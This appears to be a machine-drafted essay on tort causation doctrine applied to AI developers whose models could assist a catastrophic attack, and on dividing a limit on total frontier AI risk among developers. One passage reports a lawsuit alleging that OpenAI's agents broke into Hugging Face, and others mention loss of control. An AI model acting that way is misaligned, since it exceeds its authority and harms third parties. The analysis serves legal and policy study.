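When a victim sues, a company can again argue that the harm would have happened without it. In a negligence case, the victim normally has to prove that the company had a duty to take care, that it broke that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. The company's argument disputes causation, the third element. American and English judges have worked out how far to accept this argument in cases about merging fires, careless hunters, drugs and asbestos. The rules vary between jurisdictions, and no court has yet applied them to a catastrophic attack that several developers' models could have assisted.

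### The "but for" test

Under the usual test of causation, negligence caused a harm only if the harm would not have occurred but for that negligence. In *Doull vs. Foster* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2021), a family sued a nurse practitioner who had failed to diagnose blood clots in Laura Doull's lungs, along with the doctor who supervised the nurse. The family's expert testified that an earlier diagnosis could have prevented the disease that killed her. The defence's expert thought the clots were already chronic and the outcome would have been the same. The family lost because the jury found that both defendants had been negligent but that their negligence had not caused her death. Careless people can therefore sometimes avoid liability because their carelessness made no difference.

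The test fails when there are two causes and each is enough to produce the harm. The court's example is of two fires that merge and destroy a house. Each person who started a fire can argue that the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway, so both escape liability. The court considered this unjust and made an exception for such cases, which it described as exceedingly rare. They may be less rare among AI developers, whose models often have similar abilities.

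A strict "but for" test also weakens companies' incentive to take precautions. Suppose A and B can each prevent a failure of their own by spending $1 million, and a failure at either one is enough to cause the same $100 million loss. If B is careless, the loss happens whatever A does, so A owes nothing and saves $1 million by being careless too. B can reason the same way about A. If courts instead treat both careless companies as causes and split the damages, A would owe $50 million if both were careless. Spending $1 million is then the better choice whatever B does.

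### Substantial factors and sufficient sets

American courts first dealt with the merging fires by asking whether each defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California still uses this test. *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges leave out the instruction's optional last sentence, which adds the "but for" test, when independent causes operated at the same time and each was sufficient to cause the harm.

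The Massachusetts court abandoned the phrase in 2021, even for merging fires, because it had confused juries and spread to cases where the ordinary test works well. The court preferred the approach of the Third Restatement, a summary of American law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. The Restatement keeps "but for" as the general rule and has a separate rule for multiple sufficient causes. Sebok (2024) explains that, under the separate rule, the tort is complete when two wrongful causes, each sufficient to cause the injury, injure someone at the same time. The rule also covers a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one, so a company could be liable even if the other sufficient cause was the conduct of a rival that had done nothing wrong.

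The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more exact test, which Wright (2001) contrasts with the Restatement's. It counts conduct as a cause if the conduct was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that some group of the conditions actually present was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the conduct. Each of the merging fires passes, because each is necessary to a sufficient group that doesn't include the other fire.

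The UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in an insurance dispute, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). The judges imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient, but the judges thought it appropriate to call each push a cause.

Williams and colleagues use an asbestos example to apply this problem to AI companies. A worker spends a career at five mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine.

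The "but for" test clears all five, because taking one mine away leaves four, and two are enough. The exception for merging fires, read narrowly, doesn't help the worker either, since no mine was sufficient by itself. The NESS test does. Exposure at the first and second mines together was sufficient, and exposure at the second alone was not, so the first mine was a cause. The same reasoning works for every mine, each of which belongs to four of the ten sufficient pairs. A California jury could reach the same result by finding that a fifth of the exposure was more than trivial. In a 2017 tobacco case, a Californian appeal court expressly extended the idea of multiple sufficient causes to partial combinations like these pairs. (California has a separate instruction for real asbestos claims.)

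Williams and colleagues conclude only that some courts would hold each mine liable, and that AI companies face a similar risk. Their example assumes that the worker breathed dust at all five mines, but the perpetrators of an AI attack may have used only one of five available models.

### Who pays, and how much

Once several defendants count as causes, a court has to decide what each one owes. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover a contribution from the others. The English judge Patrick Devlin illustrated the rule with four men who separately strike a person, causing him to lose a month's wages. Each attacker owes the full month's wages because the loss is indivisible. If they had caused four distinct wounds, each would owe only for the wound he inflicted.

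In the cases that follow, the victim could not prove which defendant had caused the injury.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters shot carelessly, and one of them hit their companion, Charles Summers, in the eye. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, so each had to show that his shot had not caused the injury. Neither could, and each was liable for the whole loss. The court reasoned that otherwise both would escape liability, although both had been negligent and one of them had certainly injured Summers. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* limits this rule to claimants who sue everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed them to the risk.

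That limit mattered in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell later developed a bladder tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could tell whose product her mother had taken. Only five were involved in the appeal, so quite possibly none of them had supplied her mother's DES.

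Four of the seven judges created a new rule. If the defendants together had made a substantial share of the DES that the mother might have taken, each would owe a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the dose she took. Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the amount of harm its own product had done. The three dissenters objected that a company might have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's injury, and that the majority had not defined "substantial". The Supreme Court of California later decided that 10% of the market was not substantial. In 1988 it confirmed that liability under this rule is several, so each company owes only its own share.

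The court also rejected two broader theories that could matter for AI. Under one, Sindell argued that the companies had acted together by relying on one another's tests and copying one another's marketing. The court called this parallel or imitative conduct, common in any industry, and found no shared plan to test inadequately. Likewise, five AI companies could each lower their safeguards to match the others without having agreed to do so.

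The other theory would have held the whole industry liable for following a common safety standard. It came from a 1972 case about 13 children injured by blasting caps. Six companies made nearly all the caps sold in the United States, and they had left part of their safety work to a trade association. The judge thought the theory might be fair for an industry of five or ten producers but not for one with countless small ones. Frontier AI is about the right size, but a claimant would still have to show that the companies jointly controlled the risk, and belonging to the same industry body would hardly prove that.

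English judges took a different approach in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). The workers in the case had developed mesothelioma after more than one employer or occupier wrongfully exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show which exposure had caused the disease, so the lower court had rejected the workers' claims. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed them to recover damages from any employer that had materially increased their risk. One reason was that an employer could otherwise have escaped all such claims by hiring only people whom earlier employers had exposed. Similarly, an AI developer could try to avoid responsibility by pointing to the weak safeguards of other developers.

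Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the judges had to decide how much such an employer owes. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of them by then insolvent, and later for himself. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if the employers were liable for creating a risk, each should pay in proportion to the risk it had created. In another case decided that day, insolvent companies accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure. Under the new rule, the solvent employers would together have paid £16,780 of a £100,000 loss, and the family would have borne the rest.

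Parliament reversed this result for mesothelioma within months. As the UK Supreme Court explained in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), anyone who wrongfully and materially increases the risk of that disease is again liable for the whole loss. The employer in that case had added only 18% to the asbestos the victim would have breathed from the general environment. If risk rises in line with exposure, there was about a 15% chance that the employer's dust caused the disease, yet the employer owed full damages. Barker's proportional rule still applies to other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), six employers each paid in proportion to how much they had increased a worker's risk.

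### Small shares and substitution in climate cases

The climate cases involve the same excuses, but most of them concern what a government or company must do in future rather than damages for a past injury.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) concerned the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that regulation would barely affect the climate, partly because emissions from China and India would grow. The US Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority held that a measure that slows a problem is worth something even if it can't reverse it, and noted that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. The decision established that Massachusetts could sue and that the agency had the power to regulate these gases, but it did not make any emitter liable.

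When the environmental group Urgenda sued for faster emission cuts, the Dutch government argued that its share of the world's emissions, about 0.5%, was too small to make much difference. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut national emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It held that each country is responsible for its own part, even if that part is small or other countries neglect theirs. The ruling rests on the state's human-rights obligations, which a private company does not have in the same form.

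Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house stands below a glacial lake that could flood as the ice melts, sued the German energy company RWE. He asked it to pay about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, to match its estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at only about 1%. However, the court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable in proportion to its share, even though millions of others also emit.

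In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to use best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate. It said a state can be responsible for breaching this duty even when many states contributed to the damage, but anyone seeking compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. The opinion is not binding and applies to states. It matters to companies mainly because the duty includes regulating private emitters.

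Substitution was central to an Australian dispute over a coal mine, unlike in these four cases. Gloucester Resources argued that if it could not dig the Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales, steelmakers would buy the same coal elsewhere and emissions would be no lower. In 2019 Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, rejected this argument because the company had not shown that other mines would replace its output. He also held that a project with unacceptable effects does not become acceptable just because a hypothetical alternative might have the same effects. The mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were also important reasons it did not go ahead.

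Other courts have accepted that if one company doesn't supply a fuel, others will. In 2016 the Queensland Court of Appeal let stand a finding that coal from the planned Alpha mine would only replace coal from elsewhere. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court overturned an order for Shell to cut the emissions linked to its business by 45%. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit emissions, but thought the company could obey the order by giving up its trade in other producers' fuel, which competitors would take over.

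Courts have more readily rejected the argument that a defendant's contribution is small than the argument that others would take the defendant's place. The second argument has tended to succeed when evidence about the particular market convinced the court. An AI developer that relies on it would therefore probably need evidence that attackers would have switched to another model and succeeded with it.

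### An attack with one identifiable model

In the earlier example, company A removed its misuse filters before attackers used its model to kill 5,000 people. Its records show that the attackers used no other AI, but four rivals had equally capable and poorly protected models.

Under the "but for" test, the court asks what would have happened if A had kept its filters. The claimant has to show that the harm would probably have been avoided. If the evidence indicates an 80% chance that the attackers would have found another model and a 90% chance that it would have worked equally well, the same attack had a 72% chance of happening anyway, and the claimant recovers nothing. If the two chances are 60% and 80%, the figure is 48%, and the claimant can recover full damages. A small change in this evidence could therefore decide a case worth billions of dollars.

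A's defence is also weaker in court than as a claim about total risk, because each victim's family has to prove only that their own relative would have lived. If A's filters had delayed the attackers by a week while they learned to use B's model, the attackers might have killed just as many people at the same railway station, but mostly different passengers. Most of the actual victims would then have survived, even though the filters would not have lowered the expected death toll. The defence works best against a claimant whom either attack would have harmed, such as the station's owner.

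The rule for merging fires does not clearly apply, since B's model was available but not operating when the harm occurred. The NESS test handles this better because it considers only conditions that were actually present. The attackers' plan and A's help were together sufficient to cause the harm, the plan without that help was not, and B gave no help, so A is a cause. But a court that follows the "but for" rule strictly may not adopt this test, so A's liability could depend on where the families sue.

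Even a court that treats A as a cause may reduce the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed an electric wire as he fell, and was electrocuted. The court held that the power company could be liable, but that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the damages should reflect how little of his life remained. A could argue that its victims were also already doomed. The analogy is weak because the boy was already falling, while the attackers had not yet turned to B.

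### Several models, or an unknown one

If the attackers used several models, the test for causation depends on what each model contributed. If each helped with a different indispensable stage, every developer meets the "but for" test. If several gave the same help at the same time, the rule for multiple sufficient causes or the NESS test applies. The deaths are indivisible injuries in both cases, so a court that keeps the traditional rule of joint and several liability could hold each careless developer liable for all of them. Many American states have limited that rule by statute, which would leave the families uncompensated for the share of any company that went bankrupt.

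Assigning liability is harder when nobody knows which model the attackers used. *Summers v. Tice* would help if the families could sue every possible supplier and show that each had been careless. This is at least conceivable with five developers, as it was not with 200 drug companies. Shifting the burden of proof also makes sense for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, because it may be able to tell from its logs whether the attackers were among its users. A developer of open-weight models usually has no such records. The *Summers* rule fails if one of the possible suppliers took proper care, since the harm may then have come from a company that did nothing wrong.

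Market-share liability suits AI models less well than it suited DES. Every dose of DES came from the same formula, whereas models differ in ability and especially in safeguards. Suppose only A and E could have supplied the help. A has 90% of the users and blocks 99% of dangerous requests, while E has 10% of the users and blocks none. By market share, A would pay 90% of the damages. But if would-be attackers are split between the two companies as other users are, only about 8% of the dangerous help comes from A. If attackers look for weak safeguards, A's share is smaller still. A fair version of the rule would have to use each company's share of the danger, which is much harder to measure than sales.

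Barker's rule already divides liability in proportion to risk, but it requires the possible causes to work in the same way, as two kinds of dust might. Help from two similar language models probably meets this condition, but the claim could fail if the attackers might equally have relied on a textbook or a human expert. The House of Lords distinguished on this ground an earlier case in which a premature baby's blindness had five possible causes, only one of which involved negligence.

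Interchangeable models raise another difficulty because a second model that gives the same help as the first adds no risk, whereas each additional period of work with asbestos does. If a court measured "material increase" by marginal contribution, each of the five developers could argue that its model had not increased the risk. To avoid this, the court would have to measure each model's absolute risk, meaning the risk it would create by itself, and divide the loss in proportion.

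| What the evidence shows | Doctrine most likely to reach the developers | Main difficulty with causation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used A's model, and equivalents were available | "But for" if they would probably have failed elsewhere; otherwise NESS | A court may accept that they would have switched |
| They needed several models | "But for", with joint and several liability | Showing that each model's help was indispensable |
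| They used several, any of which was enough | Multiple sufficient causes or NESS | Showing that each really was enough |
| They used one of five careless developers' models, but nobody knows which | Burden shifting, as in *Summers* | Suing all five and proving all five careless |
| They used an unknown model from a larger group | Market share or material increase in risk | Measuring each company's share of the danger |

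### Duty, foreseeability and the attacker's own act

Besides proving causation, the families would have to persuade a judge that A owed a duty to strangers whom its customers might attack. Courts are often reluctant to make one party responsible for preventing another's crimes. The families' best argument is probably that A created the danger by supplying the capability, rather than merely failing to rescue someone from it.

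They would also have to show that A's precautions were unreasonable. A might reply that its rivals' precautions were no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied such radios at the time, but the American appeal court found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

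Foreseeability may be the easiest of these obstacles for the families to overcome. A developer that has published a threshold for help with biological weapons can hardly say such help was unpredictable. Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong if a company recognises a risk, introduces safeguards, and then weakens them because of a competitor. A clause that permits this could therefore become evidence against the company that used it. Companies might respond by writing down less about the risks they foresee, which would make everyone's risks harder to assess.

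A would also blame the attackers. California's model instruction on third-party misconduct, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), lets a defendant avoid liability if someone else's later act was a superseding cause. The defendant must prove, among other things, that it had no reason to expect such conduct and that a reasonable person would consider the act a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation. Terrorism is rare, but misuse filters are meant to prevent it, so this defence may be difficult for a company that removed them. It would be stronger if the attackers had defeated good safeguards in a way that nobody had anticipated. Under *CACI No. 431. Causation*, which covers multiple causes in general, A could not avoid liability just because the attackers also caused the harm.

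### Enacted laws, a lawsuit and a draft bill

California is one of two American states with laws specifically about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This wording is closer to the substantial-factor test than to the "but for" test, and five developers' models could all meet it at once. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broader category that includes frontier models. A developer therefore can't claim this exception just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

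SB 53 uses the definition in its rules on planning, disclosure and incident reporting. It does not give victims of a catastrophe a new right to damages. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that break them, a small fraction of the losses the definition describes.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model. Harm done by another person, such as an attacker using the model, counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was foreseeable, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's and adopted its phrase "materially contribute". Like California's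 law, it mainly concerns transparency and leaves compensation to ordinary tort law.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and its claims are so far only allegations. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state considers July's attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Causation should be simpler here than in the examples above, because investigators know whose agents broke in and no outside attacker directed them. OpenAI could not plausibly argue that a rival's agents would otherwise have attacked the same company that week. The case may therefore clarify duty and foreseeability more than how to divide responsibility among developers.

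The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Such a clause would fit an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but it would be less useful to the families of A's victims, because A's model did what its users asked.

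## How total risk could be measured and a limit divided

Courts divide a loss after it happens, but a government could try to prevent one by limiting total risk in advance, for example to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from all frontier models together. It would then have to measure how much risk the models add and decide how much of the limit each developer may use. The measurement depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

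### Fixed and moving baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline to compare a new model with. A pre-AI baseline is a fixed point without modern AI, such as a world with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes as rivals release new ones.

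In a hypothetical example, several companies make twelve releases over a few years. The yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is 0.5% before the first release, and each release raises it by half a percentage point.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 4th | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
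| 8th | 4.5% | 0.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 12th | 6.5% | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

If every company tightens its safeguards only when a model adds at least one point, a fixed baseline would require them to act at the second release, but a moving baseline would never give them a reason to act. Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome and recommend that developers state which baseline they use.

Percentage increases can hide the problem further. The first release doubles the risk and the twelfth raises it by only 8%, although both add the same half point. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore want companies to state the absolute increase in risk rather than the relative one. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

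If a rule let each release raise the existing risk by up to 10%, the risk could triple after 12 releases and grow almost tenfold after 24. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth if developers use existing models as their baseline. It especially criticizes comparing a new open-weight model with the company's previous one, calling this a slippery slope.

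The fixed baseline also has a weakness, because it still assigns 6 points of added risk to a thirteenth release that merely matches the twelfth, even though cancelling that release might make nobody safer. A government needs the fixed figure to decide whether the world has become too dangerous, while a company needs the moving one to estimate what cancelling one release would achieve. Publishing both would be better than choosing one, and would take little extra work once a company had calculated either.

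The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the case for and against each baseline in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A fixed baseline is consistent and gives everyone a clear benchmark, but it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. It could also handicap a careful developer whose rivals have weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that companies could keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. A moving baseline does account for such changes, but it allows the accumulation shown in the table, which the Forum calls "risk creep". One irresponsible release can also shift a moving baseline for everyone.

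The objection about changes outside AI can be answered fairly simply by holding only the AI part of the baseline fixed. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the risk of an unaided attack from 0.5% to 1%, a comparison with the world of 2023 would wrongly attribute the extra half percentage point to AI, while a comparison with today's world without newer AI would not. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, where the baseline is what a team could do in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. That world gets harder to imagine each year, as fewer people remember how to do the work without newer models.

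The Forum's objection about competition is harder to answer, because a company that measured its risk against a 2023 baseline could still decide that competition kept it from acting alone. It would at least know how far total risk had risen, and could tell others.

Koessler and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company's baseline might include systems it expects its rivals to release. The risk could then look small before any of the dangerous models existed, and each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

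The Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough about their safeguards for others to check them. This would stop a company from falling behind the rest, but it would not help if the whole industry's standard were too low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines may let risk across the industry rise without anyone detecting it.

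### Estimating the risk from all models together

Because marginal contributions don't add up to the total, an assessor has to estimate the total directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for a set of cyberattack scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small business. It estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI, then the risk if every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. The difference is the total risk that AI adds, regardless of who made the models. The paper calls this difference "marginal risk", but companies use that term for the effect of a single model.

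*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws its starting figures from how often similar events have happened, incident reports, and expert review of each scenario. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of, so the whole risk counts as added by AI.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn such estimates into common thresholds. They want a minimum standard and a shared way of measuring so that outsiders can compare companies. Any company could still set stricter standards for itself. Their results differ sharply between three kinds of risk.

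Anterola and colleagues could calculate a limit for cyberattacks, but with wide uncertainty. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a government allowed AI to add 1% to that damage, the limit would be $5 billion a year, but it could reasonably be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, which would put a 1% limit at $166 million. They treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, since many victims never report a crime.

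They chose the remaining inputs themselves as illustrations, including how often attacks succeed and how much more dangerous a model becomes when anyone can download it. Small errors in such inputs can compound because the method multiplies together the chances of success at each stage of an attack. If an attack has five stages and the true chance of success at each is 55% instead of the estimated 50%, the attack is 61% more likely to succeed than estimated.

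For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and based their threshold on how fast AI is improving. So the best-developed method yields a rough figure for only one of the three risks. That figure could help show that the total was rising, but it is too imprecise for setting a limit of 0.2 added points for each of five companies.

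The companies' own thresholds don't yet provide a common scale either. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's only threshold. But neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category in February 2026 without ever setting a threshold for them.

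### Why a limit for each developer does not limit the total

Even with perfect measurements, a government would not control the total by giving every developer the same limit and leaving it at that. If five independent developers may each impose a 1% yearly risk, the total is 4.9%. A sixth developer that obeys the same rule raises it to 5.9%. To hold the total at a level L with N independent developers, each may impose at most

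limit for each developer = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/N)

| Number of developers | Total if each may impose 1% | Limit for each if the total must stay at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |

The figures in the last column are almost exactly 1% divided by the number of developers. The government can use this division without knowing how far the developers' failures overlap, because the chance that at least one developer fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Five developers at 0.2% each stay within a total of 1% whether their failures are independent or share a cause.

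Not knowing how much the models' risks overlap can make the rule stricter than it has to be. If all five models are interchangeable and every attacker can switch, each could create a 1% misuse risk without the total exceeding 1%. A limit of 0.2% per model would then be five times too strict. Some companies would object, but this error would keep the total risk below 1%.

The rule is too lenient, however, if models are dangerous only in combination. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, each model creates no risk by itself and so passes any limit, yet together they create a 2% risk. A regulator would have to test the models together to find this risk. The rule also fails if a new competitor makes the others hurry, unless the regulator measures everyone's risk again after the competitor arrives.

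It would be hard to check that a developer meets its limit, because an absence of accidents proves very little at these levels of risk. Showing with 95% confidence, from the record alone, that a developer's risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years of similar operation without a catastrophe. For a limit of 0.2%, it would take about 1,500 years. Five developers together would need three centuries to accumulate that record, and their models would not stay similar for even one year. A regulator would therefore have to use judgement, relying on near misses, tests and inspections of safeguards.

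### Limits per flight hour

Aviation regulators have already divided a limit on risk, as European guidance on certifying large aircraft explains. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system faults per 10 million flight hours. But engineers couldn't tell whether a design met this target until they had analysed all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the limit. Each failure may occur no more than about once per billion flight hours.

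Equal division gave each engineering team a target it could work to without waiting for the others, and AI companies would need such a target too. The method's weakness is that it relies on an assumed number of failures. An aircraft with 200 such failures, each exactly at its limit, would have twice the intended risk. Similarly, a limit on AI that assumed five developers would allow twice the intended risk if there were ten.

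The target also applies to each flight hour, so it does not cap the number of accidents in a year. At one accident per 10 million hours, a fleet that flies 60 million hours a year should expect six. In 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety cited a Boeing forecast that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015 unless the accident rate fell. The commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by four-fifths within ten years. Airlines avoided weekly crashes because each flight became much safer as traffic grew.

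A constant risk per flight is still a defensible rule for aviation. A passenger who takes two flights a year is in no more danger when strangers take more flights, and those strangers benefit from the flights whose risk they accept. Harm to users of AI is similar, so a limit on serious accidents per million users makes sense. But an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would also endanger people who don't use it, and their risk goes up with every additional developer, so the limit for those hazards has to apply to the total risk from all developers.

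### Equal shares and shares by use

A government could give each developer an allowance, the amount of risk it may impose. The simplest method is to divide the total limit equally, so with a limit of 1%, five developers would each get about 0.2 percentage points. This rule doesn't depend on disputed estimates of who is most useful or most dangerous, and a company gains nothing from having been reckless before the rule began.

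Dividing the limit equally rewards being a separate company. If one of the five developers splits in two, each of the six gets about 0.17 points, so the two halves together have 0.33 instead of 0.2. The other four have to become safer to stay within their smaller shares. If companies could sell their allowances, a newcomer might register as a frontier developer just to receive one and sell it. Treating companies under common ownership as one would stop the crudest of these schemes, but not a split in which friendly investors own the two halves.

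Even if nobody cheats, each existing developer must reduce its risk when a new one arrives, possibly after releasing models that it can't recall. A government could avoid this by keeping part of the limit in reserve, but it would then have to decide how many newcomers to expect. Alternatively, it could require a newcomer to buy an allowance from an existing developer.

Dividing the limit by use gives larger allowances to companies with more customers. If one company handles 40% of all use and another 5%, they get 0.4 and 0.05 points of a one-point limit. The argument for this rule is that the public should accept more risk from a service that brings it more benefit. A company can't increase its total allowance by splitting in two, because the halves would divide the same customers.

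But use is a poor guide to danger. A developer can lose control of a model that has no customers yet, and a small company that releases a model's weights may create more misuse risk than a large one with good filters. Dividing liability by market share had the same defect. The rule also encourages companies to grow before the government counts, for example by giving their services away. If the government counts requests, a company can generate them automatically. A newcomer gets no allowance at first, which protects the companies that arrived earlier, including careless ones.

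### The Shapley value

A government might prefer to divide the existing risk among developers, then charge each one for its share or count that share against its allowance. Marginal contributions are unsuitable for this. If five developers have interchangeable models that together create a 2% risk, removing any one model would leave the risk at 2%, so each developer's share would be zero.

The Shapley value, an averaging method that epidemiologists have used for overlapping causes of disease, avoids this result. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. A developer's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the developers could have entered. Each of the five interchangeable models comes first in one-fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is one-fifth of the 2 points, or 0.4 points.

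Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties. The shares sum to the total. Two parties that would make the same difference in every combination get the same share. A party that never makes a difference gets nothing. With two separate hazards, a party's share of both together is the sum of its shares of each. These properties are attractive, but they don't settle what is fair. Someone who thinks that the first company to release a dangerous capability deserves most of the blame would reject the second property, because it applies regardless of who came first.

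The method gives developers unequal shares when their risks differ. In the earlier example, four careful companies hold their misuse risk to 0.2%, a fifth allows 2%, and every attacker finds the weakest model, so the total is 2%. All five companies create at least 0.2 percentage points of risk, so they share that part equally, at 0.04 points each. Only the careless company is responsible for the other 1.8 points, so its share is 1.84 points. Economists have divided the cost of a runway between small and large aircraft in the same way, since all of them need the first stretch and only the largest need the last.

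If the four careful companies then relax their safeguards to the fifth company's level, their marginal contributions stay at zero, but each one's Shapley value rises from 0.04 to 0.4 points. A charge proportional to the Shapley value would therefore increase tenfold for each of the four.

The charge also gives a company a reason to improve before its rivals do. Suppose a government charges $1 billion a year for each percentage point of total risk, and five interchangeable, unguarded models create a total risk of 2%. Each company pays $400 million. If one company makes its model safe, it pays nothing, even though the total risk is still 2%. The other four then pay $500 million each, which gives them a stronger reason to improve. If safeguards cost each company $100 million a year, all five would adopt them and the risk would disappear. Under a charge based on marginal contribution, no company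 would have a financial reason to go first.

However, the Shapley value doesn't show which action would reduce the risk. If an attack needed all five models, each would again get 0.4 of the 2 points, but removing any one would eliminate the risk. Removing one of five interchangeable models wouldn't reduce it at all. A regulator deciding what to do next therefore still needs the marginal figures.

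It also requires the regulator to estimate the total risk for every possible combination of developers. There are 32 combinations for five developers, counting the one with no developers, and 1,024 for ten. Nearly all of them are hypothetical. Simplifying assumptions reduce the work, as in the runway calculation, but then the charges depend on whether the assumptions are right.

Companies could exploit the method. If two developers of interchangeable models merged, they would pay for 0.5 points instead of 0.8, so the charge favours concentration. An existing developer also gains when a sixth company copies its capability, because each developer's value falls from 0.4 to 0.33 points, so it might share its weights with the newcomer.

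A cleverer trick is to split a dangerous model into two products, each harmless without the other. Attackers can still use the two together, so the total stays at 2%. But if separate companies own them, each product adds risk only when the other comes first and it comes second, which happens in one of every 30 possible orders. The two products' combined share therefore falls from 0.4 points to 0.13, and the other four developers' shares rise to make up the difference. A regulator could prevent this by treating products from the same original model as one.

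The first two rules in the table divide permission to create risk, and the last two divide a charge for risk that already exists.

| Rule | What it rewards | What happens when a developer enters | How a company could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allowances | Being a separate company | Everyone's allowance shrinks | Split up, or register a company in order to sell its allowance |
| Allowances by use | Having many customers | The newcomer gets little until it has grown | Inflate its use before the count |
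| Charges by marginal contribution | Having close substitutes | Charges fall, to zero if the newcomer is a full substitute | Help a rival to match its capability |
| Charges by Shapley value | Reducing its own danger, even if others don't | A similar newcomer takes over part of the others' charges | Merge with a substitute, or divide a model into parts |

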